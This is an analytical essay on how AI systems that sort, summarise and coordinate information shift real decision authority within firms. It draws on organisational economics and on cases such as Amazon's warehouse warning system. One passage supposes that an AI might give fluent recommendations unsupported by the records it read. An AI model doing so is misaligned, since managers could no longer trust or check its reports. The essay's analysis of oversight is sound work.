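# Who decides when AI supplies the information inside a firm

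## How information gives control inside a firm

In most firms, the person with the right to make a decision is not the person who gathered the facts for it. Suppose a manager must decide whether to renew a supplier's contract. The relevant records include several years of invoices, deliveries and complaints, but the manager has read only a two-page summary that recommends renewal. The recommendation seems sensible, so the manager signs, committing the firm for three years.

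On paper, the manager made the decision, but the manager would probably also have signed if the two pages had recommended dropping the supplier. *Management as a Symbolizing Construction* (Mayr and Siri, 2010) follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in treating signatures and minutes as symbols of a decision. These symbols are not the decision itself, but they give an organisation something to work from.

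Until recently, an analyst, a deputy or somebody in the purchasing department wrote the two pages. Firms are now handing much of this work to AI systems, chiefly large language models, which produce the text in chatbots. Managers then depend on systems they did not design and often cannot check. Economists and organisation theorists have studied the same dependence on human subordinates for decades. Most of their findings also apply to AI, though some apply poorly.

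### The four jobs of an AI information layer

A firm's information layer consists of the people or systems that collect, select, summarise and pass on what its decision-makers know about the firm. In a conventional company, these are middle managers, analysts, accountants and assistants, most of whom have other duties too. An AI version does four jobs.

The system sorts thousands of incoming complaints, incident reports and requests and picks the few that reach a manager, who never hears about the rest. It proposes options, and a manager who chooses freely among three may not know that a fourth existed. It condenses documents, as in the supplier example. It also coordinates tasks by assigning work, following up on deadlines and telling one team what another has finished, so people may already have acted by the time a manager looks.

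In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that firms want language models, even imperfectly accurate ones, partly because they sort and condense information and find options. These tasks take attention and effort, and the models reduce how much of each is needed. Park also notes that a forecast gives a manager one input to weigh, whereas a language model proposes an action and supplies a plausible justification for it. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real control even while managers still give final approval.

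Coordinating work can also give an AI system control, even though it holds no formal position in the firm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems now act as coordinators and, in some cases, managers, and attributes their authority to the organisation's own rules. Suppose a firm requires supervisors to give written reasons when they depart from a rota the system recommends, but not when they accept it. Supervisors will usually accept the rota, mainly because the rule makes changing it more work.

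### The right to decide and control over the decision

The standard economic account is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely control, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny. According to the paper, whether the person with formal authority also has real authority depends on who knows what.

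The model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate, not an AI agent). They can carry out one project or none. There are at least three candidate projects, which all look alike at the start. For each party, at least one project is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking blindly.

The principal's favourite project would bring a profit of B. The agent may prefer a different project because it means easier work or better career prospects. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, is called the congruence and measures how good the agent's favourite is for the principal. In the simplest version, α is the probability that both want the same project.

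Both of them can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns this with probability E and the agent with probability e. Three things can then happen:

- With probability E the principal knows the payoffs and picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. She has formal and real authority.
- With probability (1 − E)e the principal knows nothing and the agent knows everything. The agent recommends his favourite and the principal accepts. The agent has real authority.
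- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e) neither knows anything and nothing happens.

Leaving aside what the effort costs, the principal can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The uninformed principal could overrule the agent at any time but sensibly accepts the recommendation, because it is worth αB on average, while a blind choice has a negative expected value. The principal need not be lazy or deceived to rubber-stamp the agent's recommendations.

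Even then, the formal right gives the principal some power, but only if the agent's information is hard. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the receiver can verify it without effort or expense, and soft if the receiver can only take it as a suggestion. Suppose one of the projects would lose the principal money. If the information is hard, the principal can refuse to sign until the agent produces evidence that rules out the bad project, which the principal could not have found alone. If the information is soft, the principal cannot demand such evidence because the agent has nothing the principal can verify.

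Several conditions raise a subordinate's real authority. A boss with too many subordinates investigates each one less. A boss who must act before an opportunity passes checks only briefly, or not at all if the subordinate's interests are close enough to the boss's own. Bosses may also cultivate a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. All of these conditions were common in large firms long before anyone considered using a language model as the subordinate.

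### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that B = 1 and that, before the firm uses any AI, a manager learns the facts 50% of the time and a human adviser learns them 60% of the time. The firm then brings in an AI adviser that learns them 95% of the time. The manager sees how good it is and puts less effort into looking, so E, the manager's own chance of learning the facts, falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

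| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager learns the facts (E) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Adviser learns the facts (e) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Manager determines the outcome | 50% | 10% |
| Adviser determines the outcome | 30% | 85.5% |
| Nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |
| Payoff if α = 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Payoff if α = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The adviser's share of decisions rises from 30% to 85.5% at every level of congruence, α, but the effect on the firm's payoff depends entirely on α. At α = 0.9, the payoff rises from 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77 to 0.1 + 0.855 × 0.9, or about 0.87. At α = 0.6, it falls from 0.68 to about 0.61. The break-even point, where 0.5 + 0.3α = 0.1 + 0.855α, is an α of about 0.72. The same loss of nearly all the manager's control can therefore make the firm better or worse off, so evidence of lost control is not evidence of lost value, or the reverse.

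The damage in the bad case comes from the manager checking less, not from the AI itself. If the manager had kept E at 0.5, the AI would have raised the payoff to about 0.93 with high congruence and 0.79 with low. But in the model, we should expect some drop in checking, because finding out the facts is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal, and that value falls as the adviser gets better. At α = 0.9, the AI's arrival cuts that value from 0.46 to about 0.15. At α = 0.6, the cut is only from 0.64 to 0.43, so a manager who knew that congruence was this low would have more reason to keep checking.

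But the manager isn't told the value of α. A manager who believes it is 0.9 when it is 0.6 will relax much too far.

The example also leaves out the time the manager saves. If we count that time, a manager who knows α and freely chooses how hard to look cannot lose from a better adviser, because the manager could carry on exactly as before and still gain. This supports delegation, but the argument is weaker inside a large company, where the manager saves the time and the shareholders bear the losses from worse decisions.

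Finally, the table keeps α the same before and after, but α could change. If a firm replaces a trusted analyst with an α of 0.9 with a system with an α of 0.6, the payoff falls from 0.77 to 0.61, even though the system knows far more.

### Where an AI differs from a subordinate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, congruence is low because the subordinate has interests of their own. An AI adviser need not have any; it gets no promotion if the supplier stays. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an AI agent pursues whatever objective people configure and has no independent interest in gathering authority. This claim is better read as an assumption, because whether trained systems can acquire aims that nobody configured is an empirical question. The paper's next point holds whether or not the assumption is true. Removing the self-interested subordinate moves the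 gap between formal and actual control to whoever designs and configures the system.

So a low α can have causes that the original model did not need to include. The system may be wrong. Someone in the firm may have misjudged what counts as urgent when configuring it, or configured it to suit their own department. Or the limits may come from the vendor, the outside company that trains or supplies the AI model. Park calls this arrangement "stacked delegation" because the firm delegates to a system whose boundaries an outsider sets.

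These causes matter because the usual remedies do not address them. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can raise congruence through recruitment, training, career design and rules that restrict what subordinates may do. Software does not respond to bonuses or career prospects, so the boss is left with rules and configuration, and a firm that buys its model from a vendor controls only part of the configuration.

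In the model, a human agent who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, because a random recommendation might leave him with a project he hates. The principal can therefore trust that a recommendation, however self-serving, comes from someone who knows the facts. An AI has no such stake, and if it produces a fluent recommendation whether or not the records support one, the manager can no longer tell an informed proposal from a guess, and accepting it unread is no longer clearly rational.

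Another difference between language models and human subordinates favours closer checking. Human subordinates put in less effort when they expect the boss to overrule them, since their reward for finding something out is (1 − E)b, where b is their private benefit from getting their way. Aghion and Tirole show that a well-designed firm therefore always keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded, so that subordinates can trust them not to interfere. A language model's effort, e, stays the same however often the manager checks, so this reason for leaving advisers alone no longer applies.

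The model assumes that the principal investigates for herself. A manager who doubts the supplier summary and spends an hour asking the same system ten follow-up questions may learn a good deal about the reasoning in the summary, but has no way of finding a complaint that the system never picked up. Park lists this kind of back-and-forth probing among the attractions of language models, and it may well be one for exploring trade-offs, but it is a weak test of the facts. To raise E in the relevant sense, the manager needs a way to learn the facts without going through the system, such as calling the warehouse or reading a few of the original delivery records.

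### What happens to everyone else's effort

In the worked example, the AI was the adviser. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) instead models a firm in which the AI works for the boss, called the principal, alongside a human employee. The AI finds the principal's favourite project with probability E, with no extra effort. The employee can also find out the payoffs, but only by making an effort. The principal decides in advance whether the AI or the employee will make the final decision.

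If the AI makes the final decision, the employee's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so the reward for effort is (1 − E)b. If the employee makes the final decision, the reward is (1 − βE)b, where β is the share of the benefit b that the employee still gets when the AI's choice goes through. Since β is at most 1, employees work at least as hard when they make the decision. In both cases they work less as the AI improves, which the paper describes as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

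This can make a better AI bad for the firm. With the simplest cost of effort, and b and B both set to 1, the firm's payoff under AI authority is E + (1 − E)²α. If α = 0.8, the payoff with no AI is 0.8. With an AI that finds the answer 37.5% of the time, the payoff drops to about 0.69, because the employee's reduced effort loses the firm more than the AI adds. The payoff returns to 0.8 only when the AI succeeds 75% of the time. This version overstates human ability by assuming that an employee without the AI always finds the answer. The exact thresholds should therefore not be taken seriously, and the dip in the payoff is the more interesting result.

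Athey and colleagues distinguish four cases by who should hold the decision and whether the firm gains from a more accurate AI. A very reliable AI should make the decision and, in time, replace the employee. A less reliable one should support an employee who keeps the decision, provided the employee's interests are close to the firm's and the employee does not reduce their effort much. When employees respond strongly to incentives, a firm may do best to give the AI the final decision but leave it less reliable than it could be, so that employees keep making an effort. The firm may instead leave the decision with employees and deliberately bias the AI towards choices they dislike, so that they work to decide before it does. Athey and colleagues call this last type "antagonistic AI".

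The paper is purely theoretical, with no data on real employees, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly effort responds. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that accuracy alone determines whether an AI adviser helps. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reach the related result that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

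The position looks worse when the two models are combined than in either alone. The manager checks less because the AI adviser is good, and so does the purchasing clerk, who used to know which deliveries came late but now expects the AI to catch them. After a year or two, a manager who wants information from a source other than the AI may call the warehouse and find that nobody there has been keeping track of late deliveries.

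### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

Real reports are less clear-cut than the cases so far, in which the adviser either knew the facts or didn't. In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence. For example, a foreman sees a machine jam four times in a damp week and reports that the line is unreliable. The plant manager then reports a capacity problem, and the board hears that the plant needs investment. Each statement is a fair reading of the one before, but the board can't ask about the damp because the foreman's report left it out.

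March and Simon argued that uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on their inferences without the evidence, gives influence to whoever is closest to the evidence. People further up cannot check the inference, so they can only decide how far to trust its source before treating it as fact and building on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, absorption turns hard information into soft information, which the recipient cannot verify. Every large organisation needs absorption because nobody can read everything, so the useful question is where in the chain it happens and what gets lost there.

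*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how caveats can get lost as information passes through AI and managers to an executive. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the decision may still rest on an assumption that the analyst flagged and the executive never saw. Hill calls this gradual loss of caveats "qualification attrition". As a result, the executive can no longer see, understand and challenge all the grounds the decision needs.

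Two of Hill's distinctions are useful for judging AI summaries. Length is a poor guide to whether a summary keeps the assumptions that matter, because a short one can include them all and a long one can obscure the one condition on which its advice depends. The gap also does not follow from how opaque the model is. A system that explains itself well may feed a process that later drops the caveats, while an opaque system may do little harm if its test results and known limits reach the person who signs off. Hill's paper is conceptual and does not measure how often the mechanism it proposes operates.

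*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of research on how uncertainty passes through systems built on language models, finds some evidence on how individual users and reviewers respond to stated uncertainty, but much less on what institutions do with it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that attaching an explanation or a confidence score to each recommendation has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. It also warns that a human checkpoint can become a formality, particularly under automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. The person at the checkpoint may then be blamed for an outcome they could not meaningfully control.

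An AI differs from the foreman most in whether anyone can be blamed for a mistake. If the foreman was wrong and the line turns out to be perfectly reliable, the plant manager knows whom to blame. Besio, Fedtke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability* that algorithms absorb uncertainty for organisations, and in that sense take on responsibility, but that nobody can hold them to account for errors. Firms end up spreading responsibility across people and software while they argue over who should answer for the result.

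But an AI system can also keep information hard that a human chain would have softened. The foreman cannot attach the damp week to his report, whereas an AI system can link every sentence of a summary to the invoice or complaint behind it with almost no extra work. This may be the largest practical advantage of an AI information layer over a human one. It requires that the links are right, that the system has collected the relevant records, and that someone opens them now and then, so it still depends on the manager's E.

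### Managers who shade their reports

Uncertainty absorption needs no bad motive, but influence activities involve self-interest. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the term in the 1980s for the time, effort and ingenuity that people in organisations put into swaying decision-makers. They started from the premise that the people who have the information a firm needs often have a personal stake in the decision. A division head knows best whether the division deserves more money. A manager knows best which subordinate should be promoted, but may prefer one who poses no threat.

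People who supply information to their superiors can shade it without telling an outright lie. They can choose a flattering comparison or mention a risk only late in a long report. Milgrom and Roberts treated this behaviour as rational and asked how a firm should be designed in response. Sometimes the best answer is for superiors to listen less, or to commit to cruder rules that leave employees less to lobby for. For example, a firm may promote by seniority, accepting less accurate promotion decisions to stop employees from campaigning.

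In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may have background information that would make the boss's own investigation easier. If their interests differ enough, the subordinate withholds it, because the boss has the right to decide and, when better informed, will overrule the subordinate more often.

This is the main reason to expect AI reporting to return control to the top of the firm. If a system reads the sales records, tickets and project documents directly, the chief executive does not have to rely on a division head who may have a division to protect or a rival to keep down. For example, the chief executive could learn in March about a late project that the division head would not have mentioned until June. In the model's terms, the AI could raise the principal's own E, the role Athey and colleagues gave it, and real authority would move up from middle managers. People had the same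 hope for earlier office computers, with mixed results.

How far this works depends on what information the system uses. Sales figures from a till are hard to slant, but status updates, meeting notes and self-assessments are easy to slant, and people have good reason to do so when they know that an AI system compiles the chief executive's briefing. Departments can also lobby over how the system is configured, since a department that gets to define when a project is "delayed" has less need to slant its reports. A chief executive who uses the system to avoid the division heads' slant on events can unknowingly adopt the slant of the team that set it up.

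Aghion and Tirole admitted that real authority is difficult to measure, and offered some rough methods. Researchers can use questionnaires, look at whom decisions benefit, or count how often superiors overrule their advisers, though the count is misleading if advisers hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. Researchers can also look at whose favor people seek. This last method still works in a firm with an AI information layer, where they can look at whom staff try to impress in their weekly updates.

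## What earlier computer systems did to managers' control

Andrew Pettigrew's *Information control as a power resource* (1972) is a study of a British firm choosing a computer. The board had the right to choose, but much of what the directors learned about the options came through one manager, who stood between the board, the firm's technical staff and the competing suppliers. He argued for his own favourite and passed the directors unfavourable information about the machines his opponents in the firm wanted. The board chose his favourite. Markus and Pfeffer (1981), in *Power and the Design and Implementation of Accounting and Control Systems*, cite the case as evidence that people gain power from their place in a firm's flow of information.

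The board had formal authority, but the manager had much of the real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing something the boss has not found out. Here the technical staff and the suppliers also knew the machines, and the manager's authority came from controlling how information reached the board. An AI system that compiles a board's briefing could have the same kind of control without knowing anything the staff don't.

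The manager's opponents provided some safeguard, because they knew the case they had made for their own machines and had a chance of noticing if it never reached the directors. If software leaves a complaint out of a summary, perhaps nobody in the firm will know it is missing.

Pettigrew's *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (1975) follows four computer purchases at a large English organisation between 1957 and 1968. Several suppliers, with unequal access to the firm, competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Gatekeepers among the people handling the purchase could shape the outcome to suit their own position in the firm's politics. Close studies of a single firm can show how a gatekeeper works, but not how many boards depend on one.

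### The 1958 forecast

Computers were also supposed to make gatekeepers less important. In "Management in the 1980s", a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast that information technology would let top managers take back decisions they had delegated, and that there would be fewer middle managers. Their forecast went against the trend of the time. Large companies were installing their first computers, mostly for routine clerical and production work, and "participatory management" was in fashion.

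For more than twenty years there was little sign that they were right. Then, in the 1980s, firms started removing managers. Butler Cox Foundation (1987), a British research service for companies that used computers, reported that some firms had eliminated a complete layer of middle management. Others had grown without a proportionate increase in middle managers, such as a retailer that could run many more stores. Harvard Business Review's *The Coming of the New Organization* (1988) describes a company that asked where its information came from and how it flowed. The company concluded that perhaps 6 of its 14 layers of management existed only because nobody had asked those questions before.

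It is less clear that computers caused the cuts. *Middle Management Downsizing* reports that nearly all of the thousand largest American firms said they had downsized since the early 1980s, and that many people blamed information technology, although earlier research had found that it increased the number of middle managers. One proposed explanation is that the effect depended partly on how centralised an organisation's decisions already were.

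The other half of the forecast, that control would move to the top, was less accurate. Butler Cox Foundation's *Using Information Technology to Improve Decision Making* (1986) found that in most companies the technology had had very little effect on decisions at senior and board level. Some control moved down instead. A 1987 Butler Cox Foundation report describes a manufacturer that was able to distribute its central research and development group to lower levels of the company as computer-aided design became cheaper. So firms could lose middle managers without their chief executives gaining much control, and the same may be true of firms that now cut layers of management and cite AI as the reason.

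### Why divisions resisted

A system that lets headquarters see more also takes some control away from the people who used to do the reporting. Markus and Pfeffer describe a chemical and energy company, which they call Golden Triangle, with sales of more than $3 billion and four operating groups that largely ran themselves. Each division's accountants answered to its general manager. They stored transaction records however they liked and sent headquarters a summary in a standard format.

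In 1975 the company began to install a financial system in its largest division. Accountants had to enter every transaction under a 24-digit code that gave its type and place of origin. The system wrote the summaries automatically, and headquarters could look up the transactions behind them. The division could no longer "absorb uncertainty", in March and Simon's term, before headquarters saw anything. The system ran into trouble immediately and was still in trouble some four years later.

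Markus and Pfeffer argue that we should expect resistance when a system would distribute power differently from the way a firm already does. They also think that involving users in the design does little to overcome this resistance, because its causes lie in the structure of the firm. Their evidence is a handful of cases that fit the argument, and they acknowledge that nobody yet had the data for a proper test.

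Much of the fighting is over a system's design, because people focus on what it measures and tend to ignore the rest. The head of a manufacturing division, for example, may look successful on market share but unsuccessful on profit as a proportion of assets, and so has a strong interest in which figure the system reports. A system can also bring power without improving any decision. At one welfare agency, administrators gained influence from case-tracking software, mainly because outside funders took the software itself as a sign of good management.

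### Who learns the answer and who asks for it

The economist Luis Garicano published a model in 2000 that helps to explain why the record is so mixed. It has no gatekeepers and no conflicts of interest. A firm's hierarchy exists in this model because knowledge is expensive, and it would be wasteful to teach everybody everything. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to a manager who knows the answers. (This is "management by exception".)

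Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give a simplified version. Line up all the problems a worker might meet, from the most common to the rarest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worker learns those from 0 up to some point z. Let a be the cost of learning the whole list, h the share of a manager's time it would take to deal with all of one worker's problems, and w the manager's wage. F(z) is the proportion of the problems arising in a day that the worker can solve. For each worker, the firm then pays

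az + h(1 − F(z))(a + w)

for knowledge and help. The first term is the cost of training the worker. The second is the cost of the manager's time, including the manager's own training, since managers in this version know the whole list.

The firm teaches workers to solve more problems (raises z) until teaching one more costs as much as the manager's time it saves. If learning becomes cheaper (a falls), the firm teaches workers more, and they make more of the decisions themselves. If asking the manager becomes cheaper (h falls), the firm teaches workers less and lets them ask, so managers make more of the decisions.

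As an invented example, suppose that learning the whole list costs 0.2, a manager earns 0.8, and dealing with all of one worker's problems would take a quarter of the manager's time. Suppose also that the frequency of problems falls in a straight line to zero along the list.

| | Problems workers settle themselves | Workers per manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 84% | 25 |
| Learning costs half as much | 95% | 81 |
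| Asking costs half as much | 36% | 12.5 |

The sizes of the effects depend on the invented numbers, but the directions in the middle column hold generally. Making questions easier to ask could raise or lower the number of workers per manager, because workers ask more questions but each one takes less time.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace because it was so hard to consult the government at home. Now that communication is easy, they are closer to spokespeople. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because the information is easier to get.

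### A test on manufacturers in eight countries

To test the model, Bloom and colleagues (2014) needed to know who made decisions in each firm and which technologies it used. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 employees. The researchers matched about 1,000 of these firms with a marketing company's records of their hardware and software. The matched firms were in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

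The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters. They also asked who effectively made decisions on hiring permanent shopfloor workers, introducing products, and sales and marketing, and scored each answer from 1 (headquarters decided everything) to 5 (the plant manager had complete power). The researchers put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. The managers did not know their answers were being scored.

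The researchers studied easier access to information by looking at enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which joins up a firm's records of orders, stocks, deliveries, machine failures and finances. They studied easier communication by looking at intranets, which they measured by the data lines connecting a firm's sites. ERP was associated with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in plant managers' autonomy, and intranets with a decrease of 0.19. If autonomy follows a bell curve, an increase of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile, and a decrease would move it to about the 43rd. By these estimates, a plant with both had almost exactly as much autonomy as a plant with neither.

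On the shop floor, computer-aided design and manufacturing software was associated with workers having more say over their tasks and pace, and with plant managers having more people reporting to them. Intranets were again associated with workers having less say, but this estimate was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

That the effects went in opposite directions is more informative than their size, because the rival theories don't predict it. If the technologies mattered mainly by giving headquarters information it had lacked, as theories of delegation suggest, both should have moved decisions up the hierarchy. Both should have moved decisions down if their main effect was to help units coordinate with each other. If the software had only automated routine work, the workers who used it should have had fewer decisions left to make.

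It is less certain that the software caused the change, since firms that trust their plant managers may also be more likely to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimated the effect using distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP vendor, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms further away were less likely to have ERP, presumably for reasons unrelated to how they treat plant managers. This method also gave a positive effect, but the estimate for SAP's own software was 1.77 standard deviations, about nine times the simple estimate, with a standard error of 1.03. This is some evidence that the effect is positive, but almost no evidence of its size.

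The result seems to conflict with Golden Triangle, where a system much like ERP threatened the divisions. Both can be true, because a shared database gives plant managers facts they used to have to ask for and also lets headquarters monitor them. The survey suggests that the first effect was usually larger in these firms.

### On-board computers in trucks

Trucking companies had a different problem. Nobody could see how a driver drove. One solution was for drivers to own their trucks, since an owner who drives carelessly pays for the wear. But a driver who owns the truck can also haggle over each job. Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* explains who owns the trucks in American trucking as a trade-off between these two effects.

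On-board computers changed the trade-off by recording how drivers drove. As they spread, fewer drivers owned their trucks, and the drop was larger for long hauls, where driver ownership had been more common. Baker and Hubbard (2000) also found that drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with the computers than without them, so companies could get careful driving without driver ownership.

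In Pettigrew's firm, the board kept the formal right to choose but lost real authority to others. In trucking, the formal right moved too, because whoever owns a truck has the right to decide what happens to it. Better information made it worthwhile for the company to take that right back.

But not every function of the computers had this effect. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* studied whether shippers between 1987 and 1997 used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Functions that improved drivers' incentives moved hauls towards the shippers' own trucks, while functions of the same device that improved the allocation of trucks, for instance by helping dispatchers match them with loads, moved hauls towards outside carriers.

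Bloom and colleagues draw on a related distinction from the economist Canice Prendergast. Technology that measures results better lets a boss delegate more and pay for results, while technology that measures how people work lets a boss delegate less and give instructions. An AI system that reads sales figures and staff messages measures both results and how people work.

### What to expect from AI

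A language model makes it easier for frontline workers to get knowledge. A claims clerk with an odd case can ask the model how to handle it instead of asking a supervisor. The model also makes communication easier, because it can condense every odd case in the company into a page for head office and send the answers back. Garicano's model predicts opposite effects from these two changes, so we can't tell who gains control until we know which change is larger.

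In the invented example above, workers settle 84% of their problems at the start and 80% after both costs halve. If the cost of learning falls to a quarter and the cost of asking to a half, they settle 94%. If the cost of asking falls to a quarter and the cost of learning to a half, they settle 21%. A firm has some influence over which of these it gets, since it decides whether to give the clerk the model or head office the summaries.

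Halving both costs also raises the number of workers per manager from 25 to about 40, so the firm needs nearly 40% fewer managers even though the division of decisions hardly changes. Cuts in middle management are therefore poor evidence that control has moved up or down.

The model assumes that whoever asks a question gets an honest and correct answer. The survey has a similar limitation, because it recorded where firms made decisions but not who selected the facts behind them. It would have counted a board like the one in Pettigrew's study as fully in charge of its computer purchase.

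## Amazon's warehouses: software that measures and disciplines

Software can also monitor workers for their supervisor and act on the results before the supervisor has seen them. Workers in Amazon's warehouses carry scanners that log the items they handle. The company's system calculates each worker's pace from these logs and generates warnings for those who fall short. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers.

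*Algorithms at Work* (2020), a research review by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, describes how employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. Algorithms direct workers by recommending some actions and restricting others. They evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do. They discipline workers by rewarding those who comply and helping employers replace those who don't. Foremen did all of this before computers, but a foreman had to notice that someone was slow and then decide to act. If software generates the warning, the worker gets it unless a supervisor intervenes.

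### From a scan to a warning

Amazon measures how fast people work and how long they stop. The system measures speed by comparing each worker's output with a standard rate. Amazon weights output with a proprietary metric rather than only counting parcels, so a worker or supervisor may be unable to recompute the figure.

The system counts stoppages as "time off task". Long, in *Amazon relaxes a warehouse rule, also will no longer test for pot*, reports that it often starts to build up after five minutes without a scan or other contact with the software. Motherboard's *Internal documents show Amazon's dystopian system for tracking workers* lists some of the penalties at JFK8, a warehouse in New York. Managers there were supposed to give a first written warning to anyone who had 30 to 59 minutes for the first time in 12 months. The penalty for 60 to 119 minutes in a single day was a final written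 warning.

Suppose a conveyor jams and a worker scans nothing for 20 minutes, then later spends 12 minutes looking for a missing item. If the system counts both gaps in full, the worker has 32 minutes of time off task and is due a warning. The log records the exact length of each gap but not its cause. The scanner never collected that information, whereas March and Simon's foreman knew about the damp and left it out of his report.

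KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that Amazon sends managers out every day to ask workers about absences, such as bathroom breaks, and that a manager who is satisfied with the answer can stop a warning. This gives supervisors some authority, though Amazon also tells them what to check. The US Senate HELP Committee, which investigated injuries in the company's warehouses, reported that Amazon requires low-level managers to audit workers.

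According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, supervisors in France could look up underlying data on each worker, including the most recent mistake, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour, and any gaps in scanning. Amazon said it monitored 43 quality indicators through the scanners. But the scanners could not fully track "indirect" tasks, such as moving bins or training new employees, so a supervisor who relied on them would have known less about that work.

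### The Baltimore dismissals

The best-known account of the American system comes from a legal dispute. A former worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse complained about being dismissed to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints about unfair labour practices. In a letter to the agency, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors" (Lecher 2019, *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system*).

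The NZ Herald quotes a rule under which two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within a rolling 12 months triggered a termination notice. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at Baltimore for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the workforce there.

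Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. The company said its outside lawyer had been mistaken about the system's power to make decisions, and that it was trying to correct the record with the agency. It also pointed out that managers could intervene.

The worker's history gives Amazon's reply some support, because it shows that people could and did stop dismissals. The system generated three termination notices for the worker, who appealed against one and was retrained instead. Another arrived around Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, when the warehouse was at its busiest. Someone decided it was a bad week to dismiss the worker, apparently because the warehouse needed the labour, and let the notice expire. Only the last notice ended in dismissal.

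It is harder to tell how often this happened. Amazon later said that under 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or missing the required rate, which is difficult to reconcile with the Baltimore figures. If 300 dismissals were 10% of the workforce, the warehouse had about 3,000 workers. For those dismissals to be under 1% of terminations, it would have needed more than 30,000 terminations in about a year. Either Baltimore was very unusual, practice changed in 2019, or Amazon counted differently.

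The system could have a large effect even if few workers were dismissed. According to Amazon's guidelines, as quoted by Motherboard, the aim is for workers to know about the audits and manage their own time, rather than for managers to be "writing everyone up". Dismissal figures would not count someone who hurries back from the bathroom to avoid a warning.

### The supervisor, the rate and the software

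One way to tell who decides is to ask whose change of mind would change who was dismissed. A different supervisor at Baltimore might have accepted a few more excuses or cancelled a few more notices, but a higher standard rate would have put more people at risk of dismissal in every shift, whatever their supervisors thought. According to the lawyer's letter, the worker's manager "had no ability whatsoever" to change production rates, and managers could override a notice only if somebody had applied the policy incorrectly. By that account, a manager could not override a notice because they thought the rate was too high for a particular worker.

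In Aghion and Tirole's terms, I think supervisors had a narrow formal right to stop a notice, while most of the real authority belonged to the people who set the rate and the number of warnings, which the software then applied.

 It still mattered, because no foreman could have enforced a rate this closely by watching people.

Later changes to the system also came from senior management. In June 2021 Dave Clark, who ran Amazon's logistics, announced that the company would average time off task over a longer period. A month earlier, a state regulator had found a "direct connection" between the pace of work and high injury rates at Amazon. Clark said the change was meant to get "more signal and less noise", according to GeekWire. With a longer averaging period, one jammed conveyor should matter less, and no supervisor could have made that change for the whole company.

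The share of notices that managers cancel would show how much real authority they have. This measure works better for the software than for human advisers, because the software issues a notice whenever a worker crosses a fixed threshold, whether or not a manager is likely to cancel it.

A good argument for limiting supervisors' discretion is that fixed rules make it harder for them to punish someone they dislike for a slow hour they would excuse in a friend. The Baltimore worker had complained to human resources about a "rude and disrespectful" manager shortly before the dismissal, and claimed that the complaint was the real reason. Amazon answered that the manager could not change the rates, that the criteria were "entirely objective", and that it had dismissed about 300 others in the same period.

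If the letter was right about the rates, the rule protected the worker from one kind of unfair treatment. But the list of 300 shows only that Amazon often enforced the rule. Managers could still show favouritism when they made exceptions, by accepting one person's excuse for a long absence and rejecting another's. To rule that out, Amazon would have to compare the workers whose warnings managers stopped with those whose warnings went ahead. The worker withdrew the complaint, so the case did not settle the question.

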